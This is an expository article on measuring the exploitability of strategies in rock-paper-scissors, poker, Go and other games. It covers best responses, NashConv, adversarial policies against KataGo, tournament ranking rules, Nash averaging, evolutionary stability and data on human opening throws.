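Suppose a player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent's average score per round is 1/4 with paper, −1/4 with scissors and 0 with rock. The player's exploitability is the largest of these, 1/4 of a point per round, so an opponent who always throws paper gains 250 points on average in a thousand-round match.

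| Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best response | Exploitability per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | any throw | 0 |
| 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 | paper | 0.04 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | paper | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | paper | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | rock | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | paper | 1 |

Three of these players throw rock half the time, but two of them are twice as exploitable as the third. If a player never throws scissors, the opponent can throw paper without risk of losing the round. The opponent's average gain from a throw depends on how often it wins minus how often it loses, not just on how common the player's favourite throw is.

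### The sum over both players

Researchers who write programs to find equilibria usually need to judge a pair of strategies, one for each player. For this they often use NashConv, the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. If Alice plays her mix of 0.5 rock, 0.3 paper and 0.2 scissors, and Bob plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, her exploitability is 0.3 and his is 0.25, so NashConv is 0.55. It is zero only when the pair is an equilibrium.

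Adding the two players' exploitabilities also removes the need to know *v*, the value of the game to the first player. Let *b*₁ be the most the first player could earn against the second player's strategy, and *b*₂ the most the second could earn against the first's. Against a best response, the first player's payoff is −*b*₂, so the first player's exploitability is *v* + *b*₂. The game is worth −*v* to the second player, whose exploitability is therefore −*v* + *b*₁. In the sum, *v* cancels, leaving *b*₁ + *b*₂. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, point out that this is convenient, since finding the value is generally as hard as finding an optimal strategy.

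The exploitability of a single strategy is the natural measure for a tournament entrant, especially in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where both players have the same options and the value is known to be 0. NashConv is more useful for testing a training method that produces strategies for both sides of a game in which the sides differ. Half of NashConv is the average exploitability of the two strategies, which is also what a worst-case opponent would earn per game, on average, by playing each side half the time.

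Papers define "exploitability" differently. Timbers and colleagues and Rudolph and colleagues both use it for half of NashConv. *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025) uses it for the whole sum, and *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) uses it for the larger of the two players' figures. Under these three definitions, Alice and Bob's pair of strategies would score 0.275, 0.55 and 0.3. Anyone comparing results from different papers has to check the definition first.

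### Patterns across rounds

The formula for fixed frequencies assumes that each throw is independent of earlier throws. It therefore gives 0 for the player who rotates through rock, paper and scissors, although that player's true exploitability is 1 point per round. In *Nonparametric Strategy Test*, Ganzfried (2023) uses the same example to warn about programs that model opponents by counting their throws. Such a program might find equal frequencies, classify the opponent as unexploitable and average only 0 points per round.

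Weaker patterns have the same effect. Suppose a player throws rock with probability 1/2 in the first round, paper with probability 1/2 in the second and scissors with probability 1/2 in the third, with probability 1/4 for each of the other throws, and then repeats the cycle. Over a long match, each throw comes up a third of the time. An opponent who knows only these totals expects to gain nothing, but one who knows the cycle can expect to gain 1/4 point per round.

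Calculating exploitability from overall frequencies never overstates it for a player who follows a pattern. An opponent who knows the pattern can repeat the best single throw all match, which earns exactly what the frequency formula predicts, and will change throws with the pattern whenever that earns more.

If a player reacts to what the opponent does, the best response may require planning. Suppose Alice always opens a 1,000-round match with rock. If Bob opens with scissors, she throws rock for the rest of the match; otherwise she chooses uniformly at random in every later round. Bob's best response is to open with scissors, lose a point, and win the remaining 999 rounds with paper. Alice's exploitability over the match is therefore 998 points. If Bob opened with paper instead, he would win the first point and then average 0. An opponent who never opened with scissors would not discover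 this weakness, however many matches they played.

### Luck and the time needed to detect a bias

A player who throws rock, paper and scissors with frequencies of 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32 loses an average of 40 points in a thousand-round match against an opponent who always throws paper. Chance gives the score a standard deviation of about 26 points (the square root of 1,000 times 2/3, the variance of one round). The expected loss is only about 1.5 standard deviations, so the opponent would still finish behind in roughly 6 percent of matches. The result of one match is therefore poor evidence about a small bias.

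Detecting a bias by counting throws is also slow. In 1,000 rounds, a uniform player throws rock about 333 times, with a standard deviation of 15, while the biased player throws it about 360 times. A conventional test at the 5 percent level would detect the difference in fewer than half of such matches. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 2,500 rounds. The number of rounds needed varies with the inverse square of the bias, so about 65 would be enough for a player who throws rock half the time.

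Exploitability does not account for this delay, because it is calculated against an opponent who knows the strategy from the start. An opponent who has to discover the bias during the match will usually earn less than the 40 points, and perhaps nothing.

Estimating exploitability from a record of throws errs in the other direction, by overstating it. A uniform player's true exploitability is 0, but 1,000 of their throws will hardly ever divide equally among rock, paper and scissors. If an observer puts the recorded frequencies into the formula, the largest of the three differences will average about 0.027, as if the player were giving up 27 points a match.

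Patterns in the order of throws can be easier to detect than unequal frequencies. Ganzfried tested records of 500 people who had each played 50 rounds against a computer, using one test for the frequencies of the throws and another for the number of runs. Together, the tests had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and they rejected uniform random play for 195 people. Of these, 168 failed only the runs test, 17 failed only the frequency test, and 10 failed both.

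Ganzfried concludes that the other 305 people were following the uniform strategy, but 50 rounds are too few to establish this. By a rough calculation, someone who threw rock half the time would pass the frequency test in about half of 50-round samples. The tests also do not estimate how much an opponent could have earned from the patterns they found, so they do not measure exploitability.

### Exact calculation

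Once one player's strategy is fixed, finding the other player's best response is a one-person decision problem, because the fixed player's moves can be treated as chance events with known probabilities. In a small sequential game, a computer can solve this problem by working backward through the game tree, a diagram of every way the game can unfold. At each chance event or move by the fixed player, it averages the results that follow, weighted by their probabilities. At each of the responder's moves, it picks the option with the highest average.

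Hidden information complicates the last step. Suppose Alice writes down her throw and Bob chooses his without looking. The tree has three branches, one for each of Alice's throws. If the computer chose Bob's reply separately on each branch, he would win every time. But Bob cannot tell the branches apart, so he must make the same throw on all of them. The computer has to group the positions he cannot distinguish into what game theorists call an information set, and weight each position by how likely it is. With weights of 0.5 for rock, 0.3 for paper and 0.2 for scissors, his best throw is paper, which earns the same 0.3 as before.

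Leduc hold'em, a simplified poker game with six cards, has 936 information sets (Caen, Winands and Soemers, *StratFormer*, 2026). Timbers and colleagues could calculate a best response in it in about 30 microseconds. Much larger games have since become manageable. In 2025, Rudolph and colleagues released software for five games with between 6 and 27 million information states, including versions of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's marks. The software usually takes 30 to 90 seconds to calculate the exploitability of a pair of strategies. It saves memory by storing the strategies compactly instead of storing the whole game tree.

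Popular games are often far too large for this calculation. Timbers and colleagues describe it as barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and roughly 10¹⁴ decision points. The no-limit version, in which players choose their bet sizes, has about 10¹⁶⁰, which is too many for a search to visit every one.

A long rock-paper-scissors match has the same problem. Each round has nine possible outcomes, so 1,000 rounds can unfold in about 10⁹⁵⁴ ways. Exploitability can still be calculated exactly for a program that looks only at the previous round, because there are few situations to consider, but the calculation is infeasible for a program whose throws depend on the whole match in a complicated way.

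### Pools of opponents and trained exploiters

When researchers can't calculate the best response to a strategy, they look for an opponent that does well against it. The best response earns at least as much on average as that opponent, so the test gives a lower bound on the strategy's exploitability. A large loss proves that the strategy is weak, but a weak strategy may also lose only a little if researchers haven't found the right opponent.

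*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) compares two kinds of lower bound on exploitability, using 43 programs that play thousand-round matches. The first is each program's worst average result when all the programs play each other, with 1,000 matches for each pair. These estimates ranged from 1.2 to the maximum of 1,000 points per match and averaged 316.1.

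They then trained eight learning programs against each of the 43, for millions of matches, until the results stopped improving. The learners used two methods and could remember between one and ten previous rounds. Taking the best of the eight results for each program raised the average estimate to 420.3. The estimate from the pool was about three quarters of that. Even the higher figure is only a lower bound, because all eight learners might have missed a weakness that depended on events 50 rounds earlier.

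In a separate test against the pool, uniform play had an estimated exploitability of 9.31 points, although its true exploitability is 0. Lanctot and colleagues attribute the difference to taking a maximum over noisy estimates, and also mention that computers' random number generators are deterministic.

The first explanation is probably enough. Each of the 43 opponents had a true average of 0 against the uniform player, but luck pushed some of the measured averages above 0, and the method keeps only the highest. If each average came from 50 matches, its standard deviation would be about 3.7 points, and the highest of the 43 would be about 8. With 1,000 matches per opponent, the highest would be less than 2, which fits the figure of 1.2 at the bottom of the pool's range.

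Taking the maximum over noisy match results biases the estimate of exploitability upward, so an estimate that should be a lower bound can end up too high. Playing more matches reduces this bias. Researchers can remove it by using one set of matches to choose the strongest exploiter and a fresh set to measure how much that exploiter wins.

For large games, Timbers and colleagues proposed training the exploiter with methods similar to those of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing itself. The exploiter combines a neural network with a search that uses the fixed opponent's strategy. In two small games, Leduc hold'em and liar's dice, the neural-network version recovered between 86 and 97 percent of the true exploitability.

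Training can also fail to find a weakness that exists. In chess, the exploiter learned to beat a program trained for 50,000 steps, but it could not beat versions trained for 100,000 steps or more. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the exploiter never won a game against these versions by accident and so had nothing to learn from. None of the programs played perfect chess, so the stronger ones presumably had weaknesses too.

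*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game liar's poker, against opponents trained to exploit it. These opponents won about 1 unit per round against an early version of Solly but only about 0.25 against later ones. Solly may have become less exploitable, or its remaining weaknesses may have become harder to find. The opponents' winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations, though either change makes Solly harder to beat in practice.

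In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (September 2026) applied the same approach to Battleship, in which players search for each other's hidden ships, on a five-by-five board. They froze each program they tested and trained ten exploiters against it from each side. Each exploiter then played 100,000 games, and they added the best results from the two sides to estimate NashConv. After the longest training, the average estimates for five methods ranged from 0.82 to 1.22. The ranking is meaningful because every program faced exploiters with the same amount of training. The estimates would probably rise if the exploiters were trained for longer, so they can't be compared with exact figures or with estimates based on a different amount of training.

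In the card game Goofspiel, two methods in the same study had similar results when their programs played each other, but their estimated NashConv differed by a factor of two. Holeček and Lisý trust the estimates more than the direct matches, because a match tests a program against only one opponent. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that tests against fixed opponents can favour brittle programs that exploit those opponents' quirks but are easy to exploit themselves.

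### Local best response in poker

In the mid-2010s, the best programs for no-limit Texas hold'em came from university groups and independent developers who competed annually. These programs solved a smaller version of the game, which treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes, and then used the solution in the full game. Many of these solutions were close to equilibrium in the smaller game, but nobody could calculate how exploitable they were in the full game.

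Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found a cheap way to get a lower bound, which they called local best response. It needs access to the program's strategy, and works as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, it gives equal probability to every pair of cards the program might hold.
2. After each of the program's actions, it updates these probabilities. If the program raises more often with strong hands, for example, a raise makes strong hands more likely.
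3. When its own turn comes, it works out the expected result of calling and of several different bets. To keep this simple, it assumes that nobody will bet again, though the program may fold immediately.
4. It chooses the action with the highest expected result, or folds if they are all negative.

Because the method plays legal poker, it can never win more on average than a true best response. Lisý and Bowling measured its winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards. A player who folds every hand loses 750 on this scale. Each of the four competition programs they tested lost more than 3,180, so all four would have done better against a worst-case opponent by folding every hand.

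The competition results had not shown how exploitable these programs were. The three best programs in 2016 were within 24 units of each other in direct matches. Slumbot finished ahead of Act1, although local best response won about 4,000 units from Slumbot and 3,300 from Act1.

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes the programs' losses to the way they handled unfamiliar bet sizes, but that was only part of the problem. Lisý and Bowling's method won most of its money even when it used only a few standard bets that the programs had almost certainly prepared for. Lisý and Bowling attribute more of the losses to the programs' treating different hands as identical.

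Local best response sometimes failed badly. One program distinguished between all possible hands but used only a few bet sizes. When local best response was limited to those sizes, it lost 536 units per hand, although a full best response with the same bets would have won 90, so the bound was correct but useless. With 56 bet sizes, local best response won about 2,400. It also did better when it waited until later in the hand to bet, because it tended to bet everything too early. Having more options can hurt local best response because it looks only one move ahead, though it can never hurt a full best response.

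Poker researchers later used local best response as a standard check, including on DeepStack, one of the first programs to beat professional players at no-limit poker. Timbers and colleagues designed their trained exploiter as a more general replacement that needed no knowledge of poker. In a no-limit game with a few bet sizes, it found 99 percent of the exploitability of a player who acted at random, compared with 65 percent for local best response. Against a player who always called, local best response found 99 percent and the trained exploiter only 69 percent. Both methods give lower bounds on exploitability, so the higher figure is the better estimate.

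### A Go program that beats professionals

The Go program KataGo plays far better than the best humans, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beat it in more than 97 percent of games. This opponent, which they called an adversary, learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's neural network while planning its moves. Its training took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

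The adversary is a poor Go player and loses even to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones. KataGo then fails to defend the ring, and the adversary captures the whole group. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat KataGo. KataGo beats the amateurs, the amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so the three form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors.

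If the two sides take turns playing first, neither has an advantage and the value of the game is 0. With a win worth 1 point and a loss worth −1, an opponent that wins 97 percent of its games against KataGo averages 0.94 points per game. So although KataGo could beat professionals, its exploitability was at least 0.94 out of a possible 1.

That figure is less damning than it sounds, because in a game like Go, which has no dice or hidden cards, a program that always plays the same way has an exploitability of 1 if a single sequence of moves defeats it. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with one such flaw is as exploitable as a program that resigns at once. They suggest also looking at how much training an exploiter needs. KataGo's weakness was still serious by that standard, since the attack took little compute compared with KataGo's own training and was simple enough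 for people to copy.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions based on the attack to the program's training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found that the new version never lost to the original adversary. But after further training against the new version, with 8 percent of the computing power used for the defence, the adversary won 92 percent of its games. Using a different type of neural network did not remove the weakness either.

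Another of their defences shows how misleading results against a pool of opponents can be. For nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo. Afterwards, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against, provided it had a little time to search for each move. It would have looked nearly safe in a test against that pool. Tseng and colleagues then trained a fresh adversary, with less than 5 percent of the defended program's computing power, and it won 81 percent of the games using yet another version of the ring.

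## Best responses to a field of opponents

Exploitability describes the worst opponent a strategy could meet, but that opponent may never enter the tournament. An entrant's result depends on the field, the set of opponents it actually meets. Lanctot and colleagues measure results against a field by population return, the average score per match against an opponent drawn at random from it. For a strategy *x* and a field *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ,

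population return of *x*  =  [*f*(*x*, *y*₁) + … + *f*(*x*, *y*ₙ)] / *n*

where *f* is now the expected score over a whole match.

Suppose each match lasts one round and the field has ten players. Six always throw rock, three always throw paper and one always throws scissors. Facing one of them at random is like facing a single opponent who throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the best entry is paper, which earns 0.5 on average. If four scissors players replace four of the rock players, the best entry is rock.

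In a longer match, an entrant can identify its opponent. A program that noted the opponent's first throw and played the throw that beats it from then on would win nearly every round against either version of this field. Against players who rotate through the three throws, it would only break even.

Lanctot and colleagues measured how well such skills carry over to new opponents. A learning program trained against all 43 programs in their collection scored about 220 points per match. When they trained it against 33 of the programs and tested it on the other ten, it averaged 120 to 130. The programs evidently shared some weaknesses, but a good part of the higher score came from familiarity with particular opponents.

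The same thing happens outside zero-sum games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a tournament of 63 programs that played this game repeatedly. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63 percent of the runs. When they added newer programs, they found that the original field had especially favoured Tit for Tat, and that several little-known entries did well against more varied opponents.

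### Why someone finishes above uniform play

In a round robin, every entrant plays a match against every other. Suppose the organisers rank entrants by total margin, meaning rounds won minus rounds lost over all their matches. Let *m*ᵢⱼ be the margin that entrant *i* expects against entrant *j*. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum, so *m*ᵢⱼ = −*m*ⱼᵢ. If we add up everyone's expected totals, both numbers appear once for every pair, and they cancel:

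*T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*ₙ  =  0

A uniform player's expected margin is 0 in every match, so its expected total is 0 and the other entrants' expected totals must add up to 0. Unless those totals are all 0, at least one is positive, and that entrant has a higher expected total than the uniform player.

Every player's total can be zero even if nobody plays uniformly. If the entrants are constant rock, constant paper and constant scissors, each wins one match by 1,000 points and loses another by 1,000. Adding a second constant rock player would break the tie and put constant paper 1,000 points ahead.

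The proof is about expected totals, so a uniform player could still win a close tournament by luck. Over 42 matches of a thousand rounds, the standard deviation of its total is about 170 points. The best program in Lanctot and colleagues' collection averaged 288 points per match, or about 12,000 over 42 matches, so luck would not have put a uniform player first there.

### The average score and the middle rank

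Random play earns the average score of the field, which can be far from the score of the middle-ranked program. It therefore doesn't always finish in the middle, though people often say it does. RPSContest's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the help page of a website where rock-paper-scissors programs compete, says that a random strategy wins about half its matches and tends to rank "somewhere near the middle of the leaderboard". That may well have been true on that site.

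Suppose eleven programs enter. One always throws rock, one plays uniformly at random, and the other nine each beat constant rock by 1,000 points and tie with each other. The nine finish on +1,000, the uniform player on about 0 and constant rock on about −9,000. The uniform player's score is about the average for the field, but it comes tenth. If nine entrants always throw rock and one always throws paper, the uniform player also averages 0 but comes second.

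Lanctot and colleagues' collection is closer to the first of these fields. Their uniform player averaged 0.2 points per match and ranked 27th of 43 by population return. The four weakest programs lost between 475 and 648 points per match, while the best won only 288, so more programs had to win than lose for gains and losses to balance. The 43 averages add up to about 1 point, as close to zero as one could expect from measured results.

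### A field of four programs

The following four programs play a round robin of thousand-round matches:

- **Uniform** chooses each throw with probability one third.
- **Constant rock** always throws rock.
- **The counter** opens with paper. After that it throws whatever beats the opponent's commonest throw so far. If there is a tie for commonest, it settles it in the order rock, paper, scissors.
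- **The anticipator** keeps a tally of its own throws, works out what the counter would do next, and beats that.

The counter beats constant rock in all 1,000 rounds, and the anticipator beats the counter in all 1,000. The match between the anticipator and constant rock is less obvious. The anticipator pays no attention to what its opponent actually does, and its rule makes it throw scissors, paper and rock in rotation. Against constant rock it loses, wins and ties in turn, and because the thousandth throw is scissors, it loses the match by one point. The expected totals are:

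| | all four | without the anticipator | without constant rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| **anticipator** | +999 | – | +1,000 |
| **counter** | 0 | +1,000 | −1,000 |
| **uniform** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **constant rock** | −999 | −1,000 | – |

The counter finishes first, ties with uniform play, or finishes last, depending on which other strategies enter. The anticipator wins whenever it enters. It plays a simple rotation, which is as exploitable as constant rock, but no other strategy in this field can exploit it.

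A fifth program could do much better than any of these. The three predictable programs open with different throws, so one round is enough to tell them apart. The fifth program would then win the other 999 rounds against each of them. In the first round it would beat one of them, lose to another and tie the third, whichever throw it chose, so its expected total is 2,997 points. No entrant could expect more against this field. But if it throws paper for the rest of the match against every opponent that opens with rock, an opponent that opens with rock and then switches to scissors will win 999 rounds.

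### Margins, matches and knockouts

If a tournament ranks entrants by total margin, taking 1,000 points from one very weak opponent counts for more than winning 24 matches by 40 points each. If it ranks them by matches won, the size of each win doesn't matter. In the field of four, the anticipator beats the counter, the counter beats constant rock, and constant rock beats the anticipator by one point. Each of these three has one win, one loss and an even match against uniform play, so all four entrants tie on matches won, despite the anticipator's 999-point lead in total margin.

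Tit for Tat shows how much the scoring rule can matter. It defects only after its opponent has defected, so it can never finish a match with more points than its opponent. It won Axelrod's tournaments on total points, but would have scored zero if he had counted matches won.

A uniform player wins about 49 percent of thousand-round matches against any opponent and ties between 1 and 2 percent. Scoring by matches won therefore also places the uniform player at the average, but it helps entrants with a small, reliable advantage. A program that gains 40 points per match on average wins about 94 percent of its matches, and a larger margin adds almost nothing. RPSContest ranks programs by the share of matches they win, and its best entries win 80 to 90 percent.

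In a knockout with tied matches replayed, a uniform player wins each match with probability 1/2, and *k* matches in a row with probability 1/2ᵏ. With 64 entrants it needs six wins, so its chance of taking the title is 1/64, which is again the average for the field. A program that won 90 percent of its matches would take the title about 53 percent of the time, and one that won 80 percent would take it about 26 percent of the time. Those figures are probably too high, because opponents get stronger in the later rounds.

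A uniform player who only wants the title should still prefer the knockout. In the field of eleven described earlier, its total would have a standard deviation of about 80 points, and it would need about 1,000 points to catch the leaders. A 16-player knockout would give it a 1 in 16 chance of winning.

### Two ways to win at poker

The Annual Computer Poker Competition ran from 2006 to 2017, according to *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023). It came to choose winners in two ways, which *Baby Tartanian8* (Brown and Sandholm, 2016) describes. Total bankroll ranks programs by their winnings against all opponents. In the instant run-off, the organisers eliminate the program with the lowest winnings against those still in, recalculate everyone's winnings without it, and repeat until one program is left. To reduce the effect of luck, the two programs in a match play each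 deal twice, swapping cards and seats the second time.

The University of Alberta's team, whose programs were called Hyperborean, usually entered an approximate equilibrium strategy in the two-player run-offs. Team member Richard Gibson (2012) explains this choice in an *IEEE Spectrum* post, *Meet Hyperborean, the Poker-Playing AI*, arguing that equilibrium play is optimal when the biggest loser is eliminated each round. The zero-total argument supports most of this claim. With seats alternating, an equilibrium player expects at least 0 against every remaining opponent, while the lowest total is negative unless all totals are zero. Luck aside, the equilibrium player is therefore never eliminated. In the field of four above, constant rock would be eliminated first and then the counter, leaving the uniform player in an even final against the anticipator. The same uniform player had practically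 no chance of winning by total margin.

For the total-bankroll events, Gibson writes, the team modified its method to take more money from weak players. The no-limit event of 2008 shows how much those players could matter. *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* (2008) gives each program's average winnings, in small bets per hand, at every stage of the run-off:

| | all four | without Ballarat | without Ballarat and Tartanian2 |
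|---|---|---|---|
| **Tartanian2** | +1.378 | −0.618 | – |
| **BluffBot 3.0** | +1.023 | +0.251 | −0.109 |
| **Hyperborean08** | +0.954 | +0.367 | +0.109 |
| **Ballarat** | −3.355 | – | – |

Tartanian2 lost to both BluffBot and Hyperborean, but it won 5.4 small bets per hand from the University of Ballarat's program, more than twice what either of the other two won from it. The order of the top three reversed in the run-off, which excluded Ballarat's program. Only the run-off counted that year, so Hyperborean won.

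The organisers of the 2008 limit event named winners under two rules, chips won and matches won. GS4-Beta won the most chips but lost half of its eight matches. Hyperborean08-Equilibrium won all eight of its matches and came third on chips. Most of GS4-Beta's advantage in chips came from playing the two weakest programs. When matches against those two are excluded, Hyperborean08-Equilibrium averaged about twice as many chips per hand as GS4-Beta.

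Third place is much better than uniform play would do in a comparable rock-paper-scissors field. A poker player can make moves that lose money even to an opponent who is not trying to exploit them, such as folding a hand that cannot lose, and an equilibrium strategy wins that money. In rock-paper-scissors, every throw does equally well on average against a uniform player, so uniform play gains nothing from how opponents choose their throws.

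The two-player no-limit event of 2012 is the clearest case of different winners under the two rules, because Alberta entered the same program, Hyperborean, under both. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, Hyperborean did not lose to any opponent and won the run-off, but it came second in total bankroll to Little.Rock, which had taken many chips from some of the weaker entries. The Computer Poker Research Group's *news 2010* (2010) reports that different programs also won under the two rules in both two-player games of 2010. Teams could send a different program to each event, however, so part of the difference may come from the entries.

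Exploiting weak players helps only if some have entered. In the 2012 limit game, Alberta's total-bankroll entry adjusted its strategy to each opponent and finished fourth. Slumbot, an approximate equilibrium that its author had computed on low-end machines, won under both rules. The Alberta team concluded that its ordinary equilibrium program would often have done better, and suspected that many of the other entrants were also close to equilibrium. IEEE Spectrum also mentions an analysis by Michael Johanson showing that the program closest to equilibrium did not always win earlier limit run-offs.

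In 2016 the two rules at first seemed to produce different winners again, as Baby Tartanian8 came first in total bankroll but third in the run-off. Waugh (2016) then announced in *ACPC 2016* that the extra matches between the top four programs had all used the same sequence of cards. After new matches, Baby Tartanian8 had won the run-off too. In 2017 Intermission won under both rules, but Waugh (2017) lists PokerBot5 in *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available* as a close second in total bankroll and only fifth in the run-off.

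### The tournament as a game of its own

In a tournament, each entrant's prize depends on what all the others have entered, so the equilibrium of a single match does not determine what to enter. Suppose the prize goes to the highest total and everyone plays uniformly. Each of the *n* entrants then wins with probability 1/*n*. An entrant that changes strategy has the same chance as before, because its opponents still play uniformly. Uniform play by everyone is therefore also an equilibrium of the tournament.

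Uniform play by everyone is a weak equilibrium, because an entrant loses nothing by deviating from it, and two who deviate together can upset it. If one always throws rock and the other always throws paper, the paper player gains 1,000 points from their match and will almost certainly win a tournament of a few dozen programs. Even without collusion, once anyone has entered constant rock, uniform play is no longer a good choice for an entrant who wants to win. If all the others learn to beat rock, they are level again, and the matches between them decide the winner.

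*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method for rating entrants called Nash averaging. It treats choosing an entrant as a move in a larger game whose payoffs are the match results. The method finds an equilibrium mix of entrants and rates each entrant by its average result against that mix.

In a field of only the uniform player, constant rock and the counter, the equilibrium gives constant rock no weight, because the counter never does worse than constant rock and sometimes does better. The counter and the uniform player tie, so both are rated 0, and the counter's 1,000 points from constant rock do not affect its rating.

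This protects the rating against repeated entries. In the field of four, a second copy of constant rock would raise the counter's score from 0 to +1,000 and put it in first place, two points ahead of the anticipator. Ratings that copies cannot change are called clone invariant, and *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that Nash averaging has this property. RPSContest encourages people to copy and modify each other's programs but may manually disqualify exact duplicates.

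The choice of rating system can change which player looks best. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) compared ten teams at simulated two-a-side soccer. Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, ranked one team fifth and predicted that the top-rated team would beat it 62 percent of the time, which the paper calls incorrect. Nash averaging seems to be the better guide to how a program will fare among strong opponents, but it does not predict who will win a particular tournament, where points won against a program that always plays rock count as much as any others.

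Organisers can also tell the players what to aim for. *Game Arena* (2026) reports a poker round robin between ten language models, with 20,000 hands for each pair. The organisers instructed the models to play the equilibrium by default and depart from it only to exploit an opponent. Without these instructions, a model might reasonably have played conservatively to protect its bankroll, in which case the results would not have shown how strong it was.

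### Evolutionary stability

In evolutionary game theory, the field itself changes, because strategies that score well become more common. A strategy *x*\* is evolutionarily stable if a small group of newcomers playing any other strategy *x* always does worse than the established players. This requires one of two things:

- *f*(*x*\*, *x*\*) > *f*(*x*, *x*\*), so the newcomers do worse against the established players; or
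- *f*(*x*\*, *x*\*) = *f*(*x*, *x*\*) and *f*(*x*\*, *x*) > *f*(*x*, *x*), so they do equally well against the established players but worse when they meet each other.

In standard rock-paper-scissors, uniform play fails both tests. All its matches average 0, and any strategy earns 0 against itself by symmetry. *On incremental deployability* (2018) expresses this as an equation that holds for every possible mix. Newcomers do exactly as well as the uniform players on average, which is called neutral stability.

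If one percent of a uniform population switches to constant rock, everyone still averages 0, so the rock players are at no disadvantage. Their share may drift upward by chance. If it reaches ten percent, players who always throw paper earn 0.1 points per round and begin to spread, while the uniform players still earn 0.

A different payoff for winning changes the result. *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2014) considers a version in which a win pays *a*, a tie pays 1 and a loss pays 0. Let *q* be the probability that two newcomers tie when they meet, which is at least 1/3 and equals 1/3 only for uniform play. The uniform player's advantage against the newcomers is then

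*f*(*x*\*, *x*) − *f*(*x*, *x*)  =  (*q* − 1/3)(*a*/2 − 1)

Uniform play is evolutionarily stable if *a* is greater than 2 and unstable if it is less than 2. Newcomers with a bias tie with each other more often than uniform players would, which lowers their payoff only when a tie pays less than the average of a win and a loss. At *a* = 2, a tie pays that average, and the game is equivalent to the standard one.

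Suppose that every player always makes the same throw, and let *r*, *p* and *s* be the shares of rock, paper and scissors players. In the usual model, each share grows at a rate equal to its throw's payoff. The three payoffs add up to zero, so the product *r* × *p* × *s* never changes. *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* (2026) gives the same result. A population that starts away from equal thirds therefore never settles there, but keeps cycling from mostly rock to mostly paper to mostly scissors and back to rock.

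These closed circles exist only in an infinitely large population. According to *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008), chance pushes the shares in a finite population outward, toward states where nearly everyone makes the same throw. Hedge is a learning rule that repeatedly gives more weight to the throws that have been earning more. *On incremental deployability* shows that its current mix also moves away from equal thirds, although the average of its mixes over time approaches them.

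## Predictable openings and habits in rock-paper-scissors

Few people choose rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, and an opponent who knows their habits can exploit them. After the first round, players can look for clues to those habits in each other's earlier throws. For the opening throw, unless they have met before or can look up each other's records, they can rely only on how people in general tend to open.

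### How people open

The largest collection of opening throws comes from Roshambull, a rock-paper-scissors game on Facebook. Batzilis, Jaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Behavior in Strategic Settings*, analysed the 2.6 million matches played there during twelve weeks of 2007. More than 340,000 people started at least one match, and the typical player played about five. The first player to win two rounds won the match.

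The opening throws were close to equal thirds, but not exactly equal:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best opening against them | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **all players** | 34.0% | 34.8% | 31.2% | paper | 0.03 |
| **players with at least 100 matches** | 32.6% | 34.6% | 32.8% | scissors | 0.02 |
| **everyone else** | 34.6% | 34.9% | 30.5% | paper | 0.04 |

The first two rows of percentages are from the study, and the third follows from them by subtraction. Against all players, paper gains an average of 0.340 − 0.312 = 0.028 points per opening throw. Scissors beats the most common opening, paper, but gains only 0.008 points because rock is nearly as common. Rock loses 0.036 points.

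These gains are tiny. Someone who always opened with paper would, on average, be about three points ahead after 100 matches, and would need more than 3,000 matches before the expected gain reached twice the standard deviation due to luck. The best opening also depends on the opponents. Against the 7,758 players with at least 100 matches, paper loses slightly and scissors is the better choice.

In Roshambull, the less experienced players opened with rock and paper equally often, each slightly more than a third of the time, and their clearest bias was against scissors. This gives little support to the claim that beginners open with rock, but the test is imperfect because Roshambull showed players their opponent's record before they opened, and many reacted to it.

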